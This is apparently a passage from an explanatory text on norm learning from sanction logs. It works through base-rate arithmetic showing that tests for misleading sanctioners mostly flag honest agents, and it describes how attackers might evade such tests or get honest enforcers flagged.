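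An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by increasing its sanctions a little each week. The learner could respond by comparing each week with a fixed past period instead of the previous week. But this would also flag genuine, gradual changes in norms, and an older fixed period would produce more of these false alarms.

### Why most flagged agents may be honest

Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest sanctioners than misleading ones. Suppose 2% of sanctioners are misleading, and a test flags 90% of them but also 5% of honest sanctioners. Out of 1,000 sanctioners, 20 are misleading and 980 are honest, so the test flags 18 misleading sanctioners and 49 honest ones.

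| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sanctioners | 18 | 2 |
| Honest sanctioners | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 sanctioners the test flags are misleading, so about 27% of its flags are correct. If 20% of sanctioners were misleading, about 82% of its flags would be correct. Even a learner that knows the test's error rates exactly therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct unless it also knows how common misleading sanctioners are.

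Combining tests helps if they make different mistakes. If a second test has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, about 87% of the agents that fail both are misleading. But the tests on the sanction log tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a diligent, honest warden will stand out both when the learner leaves out each agent in turn and when it measures concentration. If half of the honest agents that fail the first test also fail the second, the share drops to about 40%.

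Running more tests and acting on any failure would flag more honest agents. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of honest agents, about 23% will fail at least one.

These numbers are a strong argument against removing everyone who fails a test. In the first example, the learner would lose 49 honest sanctioners to get rid of 18 misleading ones. If the 49 included most of the wardens, the learner might also miss the norms that only wardens enforce. It would make more sense to use the test to decide whose sanctions to check with trusted sources.

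In the meantime, the learner can reduce a flagged agent's influence without ignoring it. An ordinary sanction on X multiplies the Bayesian learner's odds of a norm by 6. Suppose the sanctioner has a 27% chance of being misleading, and that misleading agents would sanction X every time whether or not the norm was real. The probability of a sanction is then

$$0.73\times0.30+0.27=0.489$$

if there is a norm and

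$$0.73\times0.05+0.27=0.3065$$

if there isn't, so the sanction multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. A single flag should therefore cost a sanction most of its force, even though the agent behind it is probably honest. This is because an attacker sanctions so much more often than anyone else that a sanction on X is itself a reason to suspect one.

An attacker could exploit this by getting honest agents flagged. To hide a real norm, it can break the norm repeatedly in front of the same conscientious enforcer until that agent's sanctions look suspiciously concentrated. It can also break the norm in several crowded places at once, so that many honest agents punish it within the same minute and appear to have coordinated. The learner can notice this only if its log records offenders as well as sanctioners.
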